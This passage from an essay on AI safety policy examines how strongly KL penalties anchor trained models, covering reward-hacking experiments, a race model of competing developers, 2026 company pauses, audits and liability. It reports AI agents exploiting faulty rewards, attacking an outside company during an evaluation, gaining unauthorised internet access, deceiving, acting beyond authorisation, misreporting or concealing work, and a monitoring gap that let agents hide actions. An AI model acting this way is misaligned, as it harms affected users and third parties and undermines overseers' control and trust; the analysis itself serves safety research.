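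These experiments also provide little evidence about a strong penalty. If passing the tests is worth 1 unit of reward more than failing, the formula at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of a passing answer by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The optimal policy would use a successful exploit almost every time, even if the exploit's default probability were one in a trillion. Golechha and colleagues estimate that the penalty contributed only 2% to 3% of the training signal at β = 0.02. Their results show that a weak penalty does not prevent hacking, but a penalty ten or fifty times stronger might have a different effect.

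### The experiment that is missing

A stronger penalty helps when the default policy rarely hacks and the reward overrates hacks by only a limited amount, as with the larger Qwen model and its AI judge. It makes little difference if hacks are already common under the default policy or if β is still very small relative to the rewards, and no finite β is enough if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. It does harm when the reward is accurate enough for the model to learn something useful from it, or when training would otherwise have made hacks rarer.

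None of these experiments tests a strong anchor on a highly capable agent that works for hours with software tools. Such an agent could find exploits that its designers had not planted, and some could damage systems outside the task. It might also find an exploit that its default makes quite probable after a few ordinary steps, and the penalty for using it would then be small. Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect this in unfamiliar situations, but they tested only a chat model.

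A developer could fill the gap by training copies of one capable agent in isolated environments that contain both known and undiscovered flaws. The copies would differ only in β, which would range from zero to a value at which the agent barely learns. The developer would report β relative to the spread of the rewards, and would run the series with two reference policies, a base model and a model already trained to act cautiously, to separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of the reference policy.

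The comparison would need agents that do equally well on honest tasks, as measured by checks they never trained on. Otherwise a strongly anchored agent might hack less because it had learned less. Each agent would also need a counterpart trained without the penalty and stopped early at the same level of skill. If the two hacked equally often, Gao and colleagues' finding would hold for capable agents too, and a developer could get the same protection by training for less time. If the anchored agents hacked less and also behaved better in unrelated tests, that would be the first good evidence that a higher β protects against more than a faulty score.

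## Whether competition pushes anchor strength down

Even if a higher β did prevent harm, developers might not keep it if their rivals gained by lowering theirs. Experiments support the claim that a weaker anchor sometimes lets a model perform better, and there is some commercial evidence that better performance wins customers. If both hold, developers who lower β should gain on those who don't, and the others should follow, but this last step is an inference.

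### From a training setting to a market

In published tests on mathematics, the KL penalty sometimes stalled learning, which is why many training recipes drop it. But keeping the penalty can also help performance, because training on human preferences makes a model lose some of its earlier skills. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that larger penalties, among values from 0.05 to 0.2, partly reduced this loss. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a much better trade-off, so a developer who cares only about skills may do better with averaging than with a higher β.

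A falling β is not proof of commercial pressure, because developers can also lower β to make a model safer. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models given safety training with a smaller β scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning, within a range of settings chosen to keep them helpful.

If competition affects β, it should push it toward whatever value produces the best-selling model. That value need not be zero, and it depends on what buyers can see. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes exploits a faulty reward model, the true worth of its replies was highest at β = 0.3, but measured reward kept rising as β fell to 0.1. Customers who tried the product on their own work would prefer the model trained at 0.3, while those who relied on a ranking with the same faults as the reward model would choose the one trained at 0.1, although nearly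 all its replies exploit those faults.

Anthropic's revenue growth offers some evidence that quality affects sales. In October 2026, the company filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares in the United States. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth for Anthropic. He thinks one cause was that its models had become less useful in practice relative to OpenAI's. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a claimed seasonal dip in demand, so one quarter at one company is not enough to establish how much quality matters.

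The developers who published recipes without a KL penalty did not mention losing customers as a reason for omitting it, and others can copy a published recipe simply because it works. Commercial pressure is probably strongest at the leading closed laboratories, which keep most of their settings secret.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could erode precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

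A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both take full precautions, each succeeds half the time. If one cuts its safety to 0.75, it wins 72% of the time and succeeds 54% of the time, so it gains from the cut. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until neither can gain by cutting further.

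To find that point, consider a team that lowers s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s · e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s · e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e · n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, s is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Each team now succeeds only a quarter of the time, so both would have done better with full precautions. With five teams, the risk of disaster is 80%.

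Lowering enmity to e = 0.5 reduces the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. If the teams at e = 1 learn their own capability before choosing s, the risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, whether or not they also learn about their rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues did not write about KL penalties, and their assumptions don't fit well if s is treated as anchor strength. In their model, every cut in safety makes a team faster, whereas lowering β stops helping once training becomes unstable or the trained model starts exploiting a faulty reward. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, similarly suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. The race model also has one winner and one decision, while AI companies sell a series of products and can change course after each. Still, if a lower β does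 give a lasting advantage, the model implies that each developer may lower it even though all of them would prefer that nobody did.

### Selection on products and on people

Competition could also weaken anchors without anyone deciding to weaken them. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, including AI agents. He expects competitive pressure among companies and armed forces to favour agents that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, adds that a trait can be selfish without malicious intent. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs reduces human control, whatever its purpose.

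Extending the argument to β is an inference. If weakly anchored models sell better and companies reuse the methods behind their last success, low values of β will spread even if no developer studies why those models did well.

One objection is that people choose which AI systems to continue, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and can select for obedience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes market pressure in this direction. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also real.

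This weakens the claim that competition must favour unconstrained systems, but only if people can see the trait. A job candidate can compare companies' published policies but usually not their KL coefficients. Similarly, breeders can select only for the temperament a dog shows them. Hendrycks proposes constraining agents and creating institutions that encourage cooperation, so he does not treat the outcome as settled.

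Selection on human control costs worked much more slowly. An inherited change that made habits easier to override and gave its carriers 1% more surviving children would need about 920 generations, or roughly 23,000 years, to spread from 1% of a population to 99%. A developer can make a comparable change between training runs.

The two kinds of selection also differ in who bears the losses. An ancestor who abandoned a reliable habit and ate an unfamiliar berry risked their own life, while a developer can pass part of the loss to customers, the public and other companies. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's S-1, in which the company warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry.

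Suppose lowering β brings a developer 10 units of profit and causes 15 units of expected harm, of which the developer bears 3. The developer gains 7 units and everyone else loses 12. If the developer bore all the harm, it would lose 5 units and have reason not to lower β.

However, human restraint did not evolve to protect bystanders. A skilled liar also passes losses to others, and selection can favour lying when it benefits the liar. People under competition try to make cognitive control less effortful too, by practising, forming routines or taking stimulants, though each person has to do so separately.

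### What companies gave up in 2026

The main corporate decisions of 2026 were about security, release dates and when to start training, rather than β. They are indirect evidence of how much companies will give up for caution when rivals are close behind.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed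 on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that anything regarding safety involves "a trade-off". The model was better at complex tasks and less prone to leave work unfinished (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*), so a company that cared only about capability would probably have released it.

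However, an agent that misreports its work is a poor product, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will fix the problem by keeping the same base model and using reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This plan does not depend on a stronger anchor.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January, without an incident to prompt the delay. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up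 much of a lead of several months by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June.

That last statement appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that doubts how much the latest delay means. Outsiders never saw the original training date and cannot check when training starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. The post also notes that the S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

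Other commitments explicitly depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival slowed down too, according to Tech Trenches. These conditions fit the race model, in which a team that expects others to cut safety has more reason to cut its own.

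Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that the company would act alone on outside evaluators but leave the other parts of slowing down to the industry as a whole. The filing also discloses a delay, which suggests that Anthropic will do somewhat more on its own. But a prospectus is an uncertain guide, because companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, according to an expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

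Together, these decisions are good evidence that companies don't always give in to competition, at least when the sacrifice lasts weeks or months. It is harder to judge whether the same companies would keep a β that put them at a disadvantage. A delay is temporary, and the company can get credit for it by announcing it, whereas a high β could make every later model a little less capable, and few customers would know the reason.

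### What could hold β in place

Developers could agree among themselves on a minimum, but competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking laws against cartels. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such coordination would be legal. A government rule would avoid that problem, though someone would still have to check that developers followed it.

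#### Outside audits

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators employee-level access, so that they can assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They could then read β in the training script, but to interpret it they would also need the reward scale and the schedule for replacing the reference policy.

A more direct check would measure how far the model has moved from the base model. The auditor could have the finished model write several thousand replies, divide each reply's probability under that model by its probability under the base model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. This estimates the total KL divergence, whatever β the developer used. The auditor would need both models, and could not tell from the result whether the model had moved toward useful skills or harmful ones.

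Publishing the result would let developers see whether their rivals had kept their anchors strong. If the rivals had, developers would have less reason to fear falling behind by doing the same. More information raises the risk in the race model, but that finding concerns information about capability.

Early experience with outside reviewers is mixed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models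 without independent oversight, Engadget reports.

#### Required safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Amodei's proposed law has some of the same elements. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a series of capability levels, where a company would have to demonstrate safeguards for each level before moving up to it.

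Suppose a developer wants to base a safety case on β. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and a harmful act has a default probability of one in a million. Under the exponential formula, training can multiply that probability by at most exp(1/β). To show from this limit that the act stays below one in 10,000, the developer must keep exp(1/β) below 100, so β has to be at least 0.22. That is more than 200 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. The developer also needs a reliable estimate of the default probability, which is hardest to get in unfamiliar situations.

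Few developers of reasoning models could accept such a high minimum. A regulator could instead let them lower β if they showed that other safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on what the agent can access, reduced the risk by as much. This is probably better than a legal minimum because it would preserve the protection without fixing β, whose benefits vary so much from one task to another.

#### Liability

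Making developers pay for harm would reduce the losses they pass to others. In the race model, suppose the winner must pay damages of k if it causes a disaster, measured in units of what a success is worth. Winning is now worth s − k(1 − s). With e and μ both at 1, the same balance of gain and loss gives

s = 1/n + k/(1 + k)

again with a maximum of 1. With five teams and no damages, the risk of disaster is 80%. If the damages equal the value of a success, it falls to 30%, and at four times that value it falls to zero. But if the company goes bankrupt after paying a quarter of the value of a success, k is effectively 0.25 and the risk is still 60%. This calculation extends the model that Armstrong and colleagues built and inherits its simplifications.

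In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees because he thinks liability alone leaves companies with the wrong incentives. Liability for setting β too low would also be hard to prove. An injured customer would have to show that a stronger anchor was part of reasonable care and would have prevented the harm, and the existing experiments on reward hacking would give a court little evidence.

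#### Losing customers

A company may keep its agents restrained because customers stop buying agents that delete files or misreport their work. This pressure works without a regulator, and it works best when failures are quick and easy to trace. But customers also complain when an agent gives up too early or asks permission too often, and OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that finding the right balance is difficult. Customers may also stay longer with an agent that conceals its mistakes than with one that reports them.
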